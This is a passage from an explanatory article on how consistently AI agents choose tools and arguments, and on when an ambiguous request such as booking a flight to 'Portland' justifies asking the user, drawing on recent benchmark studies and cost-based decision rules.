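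These figures date from 2024 and are weak evidence about current agents, but researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, applies it to *τ-bench* and a variant with more diverse customers. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of *τ-bench* to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the success rate on one run. This ratio is 1 for an agent that succeeds on the same tasks every time. The agent that always picks Oregon would score 1, and the erratic one about 0.8.

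Even pass^k reflects more than the agent's own consistency, since the simulated customer's messages in *τ-bench* also vary from run to run. An agent may fail because the customer left out something it had mentioned in an earlier run.

### Same tools, different arguments

Yagubyan measured consistency more directly, by comparing the tool calls. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The models could use ten simulated tools for actions such as searching email and creating calendar events.

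The tool-sequence similarity score compares the names of the tools used in each pair of runs. It is 1 if both runs use the same tools in the same order, and it falls as more changes are needed to turn one list into the other. The argument consistency score takes each pair of matching steps and divides the number of details they share by the number of distinct details across both. The averages were 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, so the agents mostly followed the same procedure but filled in the details differently.

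Ambiguous tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", had lower tool-sequence similarity than the other tasks (0.79 vs. 0.89) and lower argument consistency (0.52 vs. 0.72).

Yagubyan then checked which kind of variation was linked to failure. Task-and-model combinations with a tool-sequence score of at least 0.90 succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for those with lower scores. Argument consistency was not significantly linked to success, and he concluded that variation in arguments was "benign". His example is a contact search that works equally well for "Alice" and "alice".

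That conclusion depends on what the arguments were for. Some of Yagubyan's tasks had strict checks. For example, an agent told to schedule a design review with Bob at 2 p.m. on March 2 had to enter that title, date and time, but the instruction supplied all three, so the agent had no important choice to make. For "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the scoring accepted any call that listed calendar events, so the agent could hardly fail by choosing the wrong arguments. In none of the published examples did the agent have to guess which of two people or cities the user meant.

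The argument score also gives every detail the same weight. Two searches for a Friday flight from O'Hare, one to PDX and one to PWM, share the origin and the date out of four different details, so they score 0.5. Two searches that differ only in whether "Friday" is capitalized would also score 0.5.

If an agent made this search ten times and chose PWM once, its tool-sequence similarity would be 1. Its argument consistency would be 0.9, because 9 of the 45 pairs of runs would score 0.5 and the other 36 would score 1. By Yagubyan's measure, the agent would be much more consistent than average, even though one ticket in ten would be to the other side of the country.

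Following some of Yagubyan's advice to developers would therefore not catch this error. He suggests recording the usual sequence of tools and flagging runs that depart from it, particularly in the first two calls, where 60% of the differences he observed began. But an agent that makes a booking for the wrong Portland uses the usual tools in the usual order. To catch this, a monitor would have to compare the destination or the reservation's final state. Pu and colleagues made a similar comparison when they looked for task variants on which agents reached different end states.

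The test would also need to ignore differences in the agent's wording. Fewer than 5% of pairs of final messages matched exactly, so a test that compared whole messages would flag almost every run.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how often agents are consistently wrong on factual questions. Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Each model attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all. The models could search for titles, open a passage or give an answer.

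Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model used in ten runs. He called a question consistent for a model if the model used at most two sequences, and inconsistent if it used four or more.

| Model | Average number of sequences | Correct overall | Correct when consistent | Correct when inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% |
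| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% |

The gap is partly due to question difficulty, because easy questions tend to produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy disappeared for Claude and weakened for the other three models.

On hard questions, consistency was a poor sign of correctness. Mehta classed a question as hard if the four models averaged less than 40% on it. The 36 hard questions gave 144 model-question pairs. The model was consistent in 61 of these, and in 52 of those 61, most of its answers were scored as wrong.

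About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" where the answer key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". That leaves about 36 real errors out of 61. This error rate is also high because the questions were classed as hard only if the models did badly on them. Across all 200 questions, each model was consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10%.

Still, Claude was the most consistent model, and its mistakes would be the hardest to catch by running it again. About 61% of its errors were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's. Another run might find the right answer on HotpotQA, since the passages contain it. Rerunning helps even less with the Portland request, because the user's message doesn't include the state.

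Mehta also ran 20 questions five times each at a temperature of zero. Claude and Gemini used one sequence per question across the five runs, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 sequences and Llama 2.3. Accuracy for all four models was within two points of its level at 0.7, so steadier behaviour did not mean better answers on this small sample.

When Mehta drew one run per question for each model and ranked the models by accuracy, the order differed from the full ten-run ranking 29.3% of the time.

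### A fixed and published default

The simplest way to stop the guess from changing is to choose a default and write it down. A booking service could take "Portland" to mean Oregon unless the user says otherwise, and state this beside the input box. With the invented figures, this cuts the error rate from 18% to 10%, even if nobody reads the notice. If half the Maine travellers read it and add the state, the rate falls to 5%.

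With a fixed default, all the remaining errors fall on travellers who mean Maine and don't know the rule. They get the wrong ticket every time, whereas a random agent spreads the risk across all travellers. Publishing the rule matters because it gives those who mean Maine a way to protect themselves, which they don't have when the agent chooses at random.

Setting the temperature to zero isn't a substitute. It may make an agent pick Oregon every time, but nobody chose that default or told the users about it, and the next model may have a different one. The default is also safer in ordinary program code than in the prompt, because Yang and colleagues' models missed instructions as the list grew.

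The default also has to suit the people using it. Someone leaving from Boston may be much more likely to mean Maine than someone leaving from Seattle, so a service could set different defaults by departure city. But a rule that depends on more factors is harder to explain in one line beside the box.

### Remembering what the user chose

A service can do better for returning customers by storing their answers. Suppose 1,000 travellers each request a ticket to Portland ten times, and each traveller always means the same Portland. The service would ask 10,000 questions if it asked every time, but only 1,000 if it asked each traveller once. If 100 of the travellers mean Maine and the service always books Oregon without asking, it will book 1,000 wrong tickets, assuming nobody notices the mistake.

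Real travellers are less regular. Someone who lives in Chicago may visit a sister in Maine every summer and then get a client in Oregon. An agent that reused the earlier choice would send them to Maine instead of Oregon. The agent can reduce this risk by stating what it remembers, as in "Portland, Maine, as last time", while the user can still change it. It should also ask again when new evidence appears, such as an invitation to a meeting in Oregon.

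The agent should store only what the user said or confirmed, because storing its own guesses can make it repeat a wrong one on later runs. Suppose a user wants a ticket to Portland, Oregon, and the agent picks Portland, Maine, at random. The user cancels the ticket by phone and never tells the agent why. If the agent records Maine as the user's choice, it will make the same mistake every time. Shared accounts cause a similar problem, since an office assistant who books for twelve people may mean Oregon for some and Maine for others.

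### Looking up the place with ordinary software

A developer can also move the lookup from the model to a place resolver, an ordinary program that checks a name against a table of cities and airports. Given "Portland", it returns both PDX and PWM on every run. If it finds one match, the booking goes ahead. If it finds several, the program applies a saved choice or a default, or has the agent ask the user.

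The resolver has to receive the user's original wording. If the model changes "Portland" to "Portland, OR" before calling the resolver, the resolver will find only one match, and the program can't detect that the model guessed. The application can avoid this by also running the lookup on the original message. The resolver must also return every match, not only the first. Even then, the agent can't use a table of airports to work out what "the usual hotel" means.

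Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose a more general version of this idea, mainly for software development. They let a model work however it likes within a bounded stage, but a fixed check decides whether its result takes effect. They treat two results, y and y′, as equivalent when

π(y) = π(y′)

where π picks out only the properties that matter to the next step. For a plane ticket, π would include the passenger, the date, the fare and the airport, but not the wording of the agent's messages. Two runs that describe the trip differently but book the same seat would be equivalent, and a ticket to PDX would never be equivalent to one to PWM.

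Mandl and colleagues point out that a check may accept several different results. For example, a check that requires only a valid airport code would accept the code for either Portland. A booking service could instead require a record showing that the user typed the state, answered a question about it, or approved a summary that named it.

Mandl and colleagues present a design but do not measure its effect on errors. They cite an experiment by Dhage on regulated tasks, in which restricting the agent's steps, forcing it to use certain tools and checking its output had mixed effects on consistency. When Dhage also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool call, most set-ups became fully reproducible. But a plan can fit the format and still be wrong, for example by sending the user to the wrong city.

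### Asking when samples disagree

An agent can also use its own variation to decide when to ask. Before booking anything, it could choose the destination five times and ask the user if the choices differ. A hypothetical agent that picks Oregon 90% of the time would ask about 41% of the requests for Portland. It would book the other 59% without asking, nearly all to Oregon, and a tenth of those users wanted Maine. It would therefore get 5.9% of all requests wrong, compared with 18% if it made a single random choice and 10% if it always chose Oregon.

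Many users have to answer a question to get that improvement, and they are chosen at random. Maine and Oregon travellers sent identical messages, so they are equally likely to be asked. The service could reach the same 5.9% by asking a random 41% of users and booking Oregon for everyone else.

The method is more useful for comparing requests. If a model always reads "Paris" as the French capital but its reading of "Portland" changes between runs, the developer has a rough estimate of where the model is uncertain. The estimate fails when the model is confidently wrong. If it picks Oregon in 99% of runs, five samples will disagree only about 5% of the time, even if half the users mean Maine.

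Mehta's data include a test of a similar rule, under which the agent answered only when three runs agreed. Accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, to between 87% and 88%, but the agent withheld 38% to 46% of its answers. For Gemini, accuracy rose by only about one point, although the agent withheld 35%. In a booking service, each withheld answer would become a question to the user, so the rule could lead to many unnecessary questions.

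A majority vote among three runs would spare users the questions, but it raised accuracy by at most two points in Mehta's tests. For Portland, a vote among three runs of the 90% agent picks Oregon 97.2% of the time and is wrong for 12.2% of users, which is slightly worse than a fixed default that needs only one run.

Mehta put the cost of three runs at $0.03 to $0.15 per question, far less than the price of a flight. The extra runs take time, though, and they must stop before the agent pays for anything. A developer may not need them for every request. Once repeated sampling has shown that a model picks different cities for "Portland", the developer can mark the name as ambiguous in the resolver. The agent will then ask the next traveller who types it which Portland they mean, regardless of which city the model would have picked.

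## When a question is worth its cost

Even an agent that knows "Portland" is ambiguous has to decide whether to interrupt the user. Suppose it favours Oregon. Let p be the probability that the user does mean Oregon, L the loss from booking the wrong city, and c the cost of asking. If the agent books without asking, it loses L whenever the user meant Maine, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks and gets a clear answer, it loses only c. It should therefore ask when

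(1 − p)L > c

In an invented example, an agent has a 90% chance of guessing correctly (p = 0.9), a wrong guess loses $300 (L = $300), and asking costs $2 (c = $2). Guessing has an expected loss of 0.1 × $300 = $30, far more than the cost of asking, so the agent should ask. At $30 an hour, $2 covers four minutes of the user's time, enough to read the question, answer it and get back to work.

By the same rule, an agent can skip the question when its confidence is at least 1 − c/L. That threshold is 99.3% for a $300 flight and 80% for a $10 bus ticket, so an agent that is 90% sure should ask about the flight and guess about the bus.

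An agent that doesn't ask should choose the action with the lowest expected loss, even if that action doesn't match the most likely meaning of the request. Suppose a user asks an agent to "get rid of" an old folder, and there is a 90% chance that they want it deleted and a 10% chance that they want it archived. Deleting a folder they wanted archived costs $300, and archiving one they wanted deleted costs $5. The expected loss is 0.1 × $300 = $30 for deleting and 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 for archiving, so without asking, the agent should archive the folder. A question would therefore save $4.50 rather than $30. In general, the value of a question is the expected loss of the best action without the reply, minus the expected loss with it.

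In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz argued that software should reason this way. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could put meetings in their calendar. It compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing, which produced two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing if the user was unlikely to want a meeting scheduled, went ahead if they almost certainly wanted one, and asked if the probability fell between the thresholds.

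### Mistakes the user can undo

A wrong ticket costs less if the user can cancel it, as they can under the 24-hour rule if they book a week or more ahead. Suppose a mistake costs $5 if the user notices in time and $300 if they don't, and let q be the chance that they notice. The expected loss from guessing becomes:

(1 − p) × [5q + 300(1 − q)]

If q is 80%, this is 0.1 × ($4 + $60) = $6.40, so the agent should still ask. If q is 99%, it is 0.1 × ($4.95 + $3), or about $0.80, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The two options break even when q is about 95%.

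A clearly stated assumption might work 99% of the time if the user is reading the conversation when the agent writes, "Booking Portland, Oregon. You can cancel free until tomorrow." But the same message doesn't help in an email that the user opens at the airport. The value of stating an assumption therefore depends on how often users read it in time, which a developer can measure by counting how many wrong bookings users cancel before the deadline.

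A confirmation before payment also makes an early question less valuable. Suppose the agent always shows a summary before it pays, users catch a wrong city 95% of the time, and searching again costs $1. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × (0.95 × $1 + 0.05 × $300), or about $1.60, which is less than the $2 cost of asking. If the summary shows only "Portland" and users catch the mistake half the time, the expected loss rises to about $15 and the agent should ask at the start.

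### Replies that come late or don't help

The basic rule assumes that the user answers at once and that the answer settles the matter. Let r be the chance that it does, and d the cost of waiting. If an unhelpful reply leaves the agent where it started, it should ask when

r × (expected loss from guessing) > c + d

Suppose 70% of replies settle the question, and there is a 10% chance that the fare rises by $40 while the agent waits, so d is $4. For the non-cancellable ticket, asking saves 0.7 × $30 = $21 and costs $6. For the cancellable ticket with an 80% chance of notice, asking saves only 0.7 × $6.40 = $4.48, which is less than the $6 cost, so the agent should now book and tell the user what it assumed. If the airline will hold the fare for free, the delay costs almost nothing and asking is better again.

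A reply can also be wrong. If users name the wrong city 2% of the time, an agent that obeys the reply has an expected loss of $6 on a $300 ticket. An agent that is 99% sure of the city because it has seen the invitation has an expected loss of $3, so ignoring the invitation and obeying the reply would be worse. If the reply and the invitation conflict, the agent should point out the conflict and ask again.

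### Estimating the probability from samples

Developers can estimate L from the fare and c from the value of the user's time, but p is much harder to estimate. The estimate also has to be accurate, because on the $300 flight an agent should ask if it is 99% sure but book if it is 99.5% sure.

One estimate comes from the disagreement among repeated samples, which researchers often summarise as entropy:

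H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples with meaning i. If all ten samples say Oregon, the entropy is zero. If nine say Oregon and one says Maine, it is 0.47 bits, and an even split gives one bit. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, surveys methods of this kind. They include semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning so that "Portland, OR" and "PDX" count as the same, and input clarification ensembling, in which the model writes several clarified versions of a request and compares the results.

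Sampling can reveal serious doubt but can't easily rule it out. Even if the model chooses Oregon in 100 samples in a row, it could still have a 3% chance of choosing Maine. To be 95% confident that this chance is below the 0.67% required for the flight, a developer would need to see Oregon in about 450 samples in a row.

Matsnev rules out sampling for most deployed agents because it takes too many model calls. An agent that takes 20 steps and samples each one five times needs 100 calls. But an agent doesn't have to sample every step. Sampling five extra interpretations just before a purchase would add five calls and need only ordinary text from the model's provider.

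### The model's own report

It is cheaper to ask the model how sure it is. Matsnev tried this with five models on three sets of simulated tasks: shopping online, doing household chores in a text game, and using copies of real websites. The agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 1 after each action. He measured the scores' accuracy with expected calibration error, which sorts tasks into groups by stated confidence:

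error = Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

If an agent reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds in half of them, the error is 0.4. GPT-5.1's error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and all five models were overconfident. Some of the error may arise because the agent rated its latest action while the success rate covers the whole task, but a developer still can't safely use these confidence scores in the cost rule. An agent that reports 99.5% confidence would book the flight rather than ask a $2 question, and if it is right only 90% of the time, the expected loss from booking is $30.

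A single score also mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure because the shop sells forty similar shirts or because the user never mentioned a size, and asking the user helps only with the size. Matsnev therefore had the agent report two numbers before each step took effect, its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request, u. The value of u was 0 if the request had only one correct reading, 0.5 if it left open a choice on which the user probably had a preference, and 1 if critical details were missing. The agent had to ask if u was 0.5 or more.

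To test this, he removed details from half of the shopping and household tasks. "Put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full instruction. The table compares the two-score method with prompting the agent only for its confidence in the action. The measure is F1 for the decision to ask. It is 1 if the agent asks about every incomplete task and no others.

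| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.367 | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.116 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 | 0.756 | 0.087 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.074 | 0.505 | 0.433 | 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.165 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.722 |

The second score helped in nine of the ten comparisons, but the two-score method still did not clearly beat asking every time on this measure. With half the tasks incomplete, an agent that always asked would score about 0.67, while the two-score method averaged 0.46 on shopping tasks and 0.68 on household tasks. The method avoided many unnecessary questions in the household tasks, where 94% of the tasks GPT-5.1 asked about were incomplete. In the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the incomplete tasks, and most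 of the tasks it asked about were complete.

The two-score prompt also gave more detailed instructions. It told the agent to "be meticulous", described the signs of an unstated preference and required a question above the threshold. The one-score prompt only told the agent to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. A one-score prompt with the same level of detail might have closed much of the gap.

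The extra instructions may make agents worse at the task itself. Average success across all the tests was 28.6% with one score and 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes the fall to agents using their reasoning to judge whether the request was clear, though a difference this small could be chance. DeepSeek's success on the incomplete household set fell much more, from 54.0% to 22.9%.

Changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 made little difference to the average F1. Raising it to 0.75 lowered the average to 0.29 on shopping and 0.50 on household tasks. A fixed threshold also fits poorly with the cost rule, because the agent would ask just as readily about a $10 purchase as about a $300 one. Also, u is not a probability. A developer could turn it into one by recording how often guesses fail at each value of u, but would need enough real requests.

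### Expected information gain

An agent can also compare possible questions by how much each would reduce its uncertainty. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of the user's goal before the question, minus the average entropy after the reply:

gain = H(goal | conversation) − average of H(goal | conversation, question, reply)

If an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to Portland, Oregon, and 0.1 to Portland, Maine, the entropy is 0.47 bits. An answer to "Which Portland?" would reduce the entropy to zero, for a gain of 0.47 bits. Asking "Do you want to go to Portland?" would gain nothing, since the user would say yes in either case.

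Information gain doesn't account for money. If the user is equally likely to want an aisle or a window seat, asking which one gains one bit, more than twice as much as asking about the city. An agent that maximised information gain would ask about the seat first, although a wrong seat costs the user very little. The agent still needs L and c to decide whether to ask.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used this idea to train a separate model, the clarifier, that decides whether to put a question to the user after the agent makes a tool call. They couldn't calculate the full formula, because a user might have any number of goals and give any number of replies. Instead, they used a reward much like CIGAsk's, based on how much the actual reply raised the probability of the user's true goal:

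reward = (1/m) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)]

Here m is the number of tokens in a written description of the goal, so a longer description doesn't earn a larger reward. If the clarifier stays silent, the reward is zero.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the grey sneakers scores −0.05 because the reply adds no information. Asking how they want to pay scores 0.65, meaning the reply made each token of the goal nearly twice as likely on average.

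The researchers first trained the clarifier with a cooperative simulated user. The clarifier learned to keep asking "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", and the simulated user responded by revealing the next part of the goal. The researchers then switched to a stricter simulated user that answered vague questions with "No, that's all", so the clarifier had to ask about something specific.

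They trained a small Qwen model as a clarifier on retail tasks from *τ-bench*, then tested it with five different agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with it. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, and tasks took only 0.3 more steps. An untrained model with more than four times as many parameters asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%.

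The 3.7-point gain gives equal weight to the retail and airline averages. Success rose by 1.4 points on retail tasks and 5.4 on airline tasks, so the gain would be about 2.6 points if every task counted equally. A test with one of the agents, Qwen3-8B, suggests why the gain isn't larger. The agent completed 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the clarifier, and 18.0% when the user gave every detail at the start. Most of the failures had nothing to do with missing information, so no question could have prevented them.

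More questions didn't always help. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that a long exchange distracts the agent from the details that matter. A clarifier trained to get high ratings for question quality from a judge model asked 2.9 questions per task, and the agent completed only 13.2% of tasks, fewer than with no questions.

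The clarifier can also ask too late, because it runs only after a tool call. In one airline task, the customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", and it wasn't clear whether the limit covered the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The clarifier asked about this only after the agent had bought the upgrade. A booking agent would have to run the clarifier before any tool call that spends money.

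The training also requires knowing the user's true goal, which a company rarely does for real customers. And the reward has no penalty for taking up the user's time, so asking any question with a positive gain scores higher than not asking.

### Tracing each argument to its source

She and colleagues dispense with the probability altogether. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, checks each tool call before it runs by looking for evidence in the user's request and the results of earlier calls. It first checks that the tool suits the current step of the task. It then checks that each argument comes from something in the conversation, except for text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. Finally, it checks that the evidence doesn't support a different action equally well. If t is the tool and a its arguments, the last condition is:

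there is no (t′, a′) ≠ (t, a) that the evidence also supports

In the Chicago request, "Portland" is evidence for both PDX and PWM, so ProvenanceGuard should block the purchase and have the agent ask. The last check is a separate language model call that doesn't see the agent's choice, so it can't simply justify that choice.

The result is a yes or no, so a meaning with a 10% chance blocks the purchase just as one with a 50% chance does, if the checking model classifies both as supported by its own standard. The system takes some account of L by checking tools that change something, such as those that send money, and skipping tools that only look things up, but it treats a $10 payment the same as a $10,000 one.

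She and colleagues tested the system with 11 language models on two sets of recorded agent runs. One set came from Agent-SafetyBench tasks in which agents tend to act without the necessary information, and the other from WorkBench, a set of office tasks. They compared the three-stage system with a model that only judged whether each action matched the user's intent, and with a single prompt that described all the checks.

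| | Direct judgement | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Bad runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Good runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The large improvement on Agent-SafetyBench is the more relevant one, because most of those failures involve unclear requests. On WorkBench, the system missed more bad runs than direct judgement did with both GPT-5 (7.4% against 2.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (19.5% against 13.1%). In some successful WorkBench runs, the agent may also have guessed correctly when it should have asked a question.

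The cost rule shows when the extra interruptions are worth it. Suppose a service receives 100 ambiguous booking requests and 900 clear ones, and the Agent-SafetyBench averages hold. Compared with direct judgement, ProvenanceGuard would pause to ask about 42 more of the ambiguous requests and 32 more of the clear ones. If a guess has an expected loss of $30 and a question costs $2, the 42 useful questions save about $1,180 after the cost of asking, and the 32 needless ones waste about $65. If the service instead sold $10 bus tickets, with an expected loss of $1 per guess and the same $2 cost per question, all 74 extra questions would lose money.

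The number of needless stops is uncertain because the Agent-SafetyBench set contained only 34 good runs. The checks cost an average of about $0.011 per case for the four commercial models whose costs the researchers measured. They took 2.9 seconds per case with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

### A guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is an older statistical technique that lets a developer choose an error rate in advance. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in a method called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask a person which of several actions to take.

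Applied to bookings, it would work as follows. The model gives each possible meaning a score from 0 to 1. The developer collects n past requests whose meanings are known and, for each one, subtracts the score of the correct meaning from 1. These results measure how badly the model did. To allow an error rate of ε, the developer sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it t. For a new request, the agent keeps every meaning that scores at least 1 − t. If only one remains, the agent acts on it, and if several remain, it asks. The method guarantees that

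P(the correct meaning is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

With 99 past requests and an error rate of 10%, t is the 90th smallest result. Suppose t is 0.85, so the agent keeps any meaning that scores at least 0.15. If Oregon scores 0.9 and Maine 0.1, the agent keeps only Oregon and books it. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the agent keeps both and asks.

Unlike the cost rule, this method works even if the model is overconfident, because the past requests show how reliable its scores are. A model with unreliable scores asks more often. But the guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the past ones, so a service that collected its examples in Seattle and then opened in Boston would lose it. The guarantee also requires that the correct meaning be on the list and that the user answer the question correctly.

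The guarantee is also an average over all requests, so an agent that always books Oregon could meet a 10% limit and still fail every traveller who means Maine. A developer could choose a lower limit, such as the 0.67% at which a $2 question breaks even on a $300 ticket, but the method would then need at least 149 past requests before it could rule out any meaning.

### Measuring what questions are worth

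Another way to find out whether a question is worth asking is to run the task without the answer and see what happens. Pu and colleagues did this in *LHAW*, using complete tasks from three existing tests of agents: MCP-Atlas, which requires agents to use a variety of online tools; TheAgentCompany, set in a simulated software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing real software. A language model identified removable details in each task and rated how much the agent needed each one and how easily the agent could work it out. The researchers used these ratings to choose which details to delete. In one task, they deleted the colour from the instruction "change the background color of top-header cells to skyblue (#87CEEB)".

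The researchers then had agents attempt each incomplete version several times and sorted the versions by result. A version is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the end results differ, and benign if every attempt reaches the same successful result. Deleting a detail can create a different but complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", so the researchers discarded such versions. The final set has 285 versions, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

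The classes correspond roughly to values of 1 − p in the cost rule. The agent's guess is nearly always right in a benign version, where a question adds nothing, and nearly always fails in an outcome-critical version. The classes are based on what agents did, so they don't depend on a model's estimate of its own certainty.

Pu and colleagues next compared agents that could ask a simulated user questions with agents that couldn't. The table shows the results on the 100 MCP-Atlas versions. An agent passed if at least one of its three attempts succeeded. The last column shows the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions asked.

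| Model | Attempts with a question | Passed, couldn't ask | Passed, could ask | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had passed all of these tasks with complete instructions, so asking questions recovered more than half of the drop in its pass rate caused by incomplete ones. Nearly all the improvement came from the outcome-critical versions, where its pass rate rose from 14% to 70%. It rose only from 73% to 77% on divergent versions and from 90% to 100% on benign ones. GPT-5.2's pass rate on benign versions fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, though that is a difference of only two versions out of 20.

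An agent that asks too often for one kind of work can ask about the right amount for another. GPT-5.2 asked most often on all three tests. On MCP-Atlas it gained the same 32 points as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but less than half as much per question. The paper also ranks it last in gain per question on TheAgentCompany, although it ties with Sonnet at 0.04 when gain is measured by pass rate. On SWE-Bench Pro, it asked in 81% of attempts and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing.

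In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only if going ahead "would lead to a factual failure". The agent asked 124 questions in 300 attempts, down from 186 under the original prompt. Its gain from asking, measured here by the share of each task completed, fell from 23.3 to 16.7 points.

The questions the agent dropped were, on average, almost as useful as those it kept. The 62 it dropped had added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 each, while the 124 it kept added 0.13 each. When told that a supervisor was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, the agent asked 80 more questions than under the original prompt, but they added only 2.3 points, or 0.03 each. Those extra questions would be worthwhile only if interrupting the supervisor had almost no downside. These comparisons use separate attempts with one model, so the values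 per question are approximate.

*LHAW* tests missing information rather than competing meanings, but one of its results suggests that competing meanings could be harder. When *LHAW* replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them, Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate without questions was 19.2%, compared with 29.6% after deletion. The paper suggests that a vague phrase encourages a confident wrong guess, while a gap is easier to notice. "Portland" may have the same effect, because the request looks complete.

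The agents also had help that they may not get in real use. Pu and colleagues told them that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it, and the simulated user never tired of questions. The study did not weigh the user's time against the benefit of asking, so its results show how much questions helped but not whether the help was worth the interruption. To find out for the Portland request, a developer would have to run it for travellers who mean Oregon and others who mean Maine, in realistic proportions, and compare the cost of the wrong tickets with the time real users spend answering.

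## What to ask, when to ask it, and how to state an assumption

Once an agent has decided that a question is worth asking, it has to choose how to word it. For the Chicago user's flight, it could ask an open question: "Could you tell me more about where you're going?" It could offer a choice: "Portland, Oregon (PDX), or Portland, Maine (PWM)?" Or it could ask a compound question: "Which Portland do you want, what's your budget, and will you check any bags?"

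| Question | What a good reply settles | What the user has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The city, and perhaps the purpose of the trip | Work out what the agent needs to know, then write it | The user replies "downtown Portland" |
| Two-way choice | The city | Type one word | The user wants neither city |
| Compound | The city, the budget and the bags | Give three answers, at least one of which takes some thought | The user replies "under $300, one bag" |

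The two-way choice suits this request because the agent already knows what it is unsure about. Naming the state is more helpful than giving the airport code, since many travellers wouldn't recognise PWM. Adding "or somewhere else?" covers the case where the agent's list is incomplete. An open question is better when the agent has no list to offer, as when a new customer asks for "the usual hotel".

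The compound question saves a second interruption if the agent needs all three answers, but it can't know whether it does until it searches for flights. The budget matters only if the cheapest seat is expensive, and the bags only if they change which fare is cheapest. For example, they would if one airline charges $180 plus $40 for a bag and another charges $200 with a bag included.

### Which missing details matter

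The best evidence on what to ask about comes from software repair, where automatic tests can check whether an agent has fixed a problem. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) took 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects and used GPT-5 to rewrite each one without certain kinds of information, such as the error message or the software version. An agent built on Seed-OSS solved 23.7% of the 700 incomplete versions it attempted, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

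To estimate how much each kind of information mattered, the researchers trained a model to predict success from the kinds that were present. They then calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the things that contributed to it. The Shapley value of a kind of information i is:

value(i) = average of [prediction with i added − prediction without i]

The average covers every order in which the kinds could be added, so a detail that helps only when combined with another still gets some credit. The table shows each kind's share of the total.

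| Missing information | Share of total impact |
|---|---|
| What went wrong, such as an error message | 34.0% |
| How to implement the fix | 18.4% |
| Software version and settings | 16.3% |
| Steps that reproduce the problem | 14.3% |
| What should happen instead | 10.5% |
| Outside documents and links | 6.5% |

Error messages may rank first because they often name the file where the program failed. The ranking is rough because the margins of error overlap. The researchers also averaged the size of each effect regardless of its direction, so a detail with a large share was linked to the outcome but may not always have helped.

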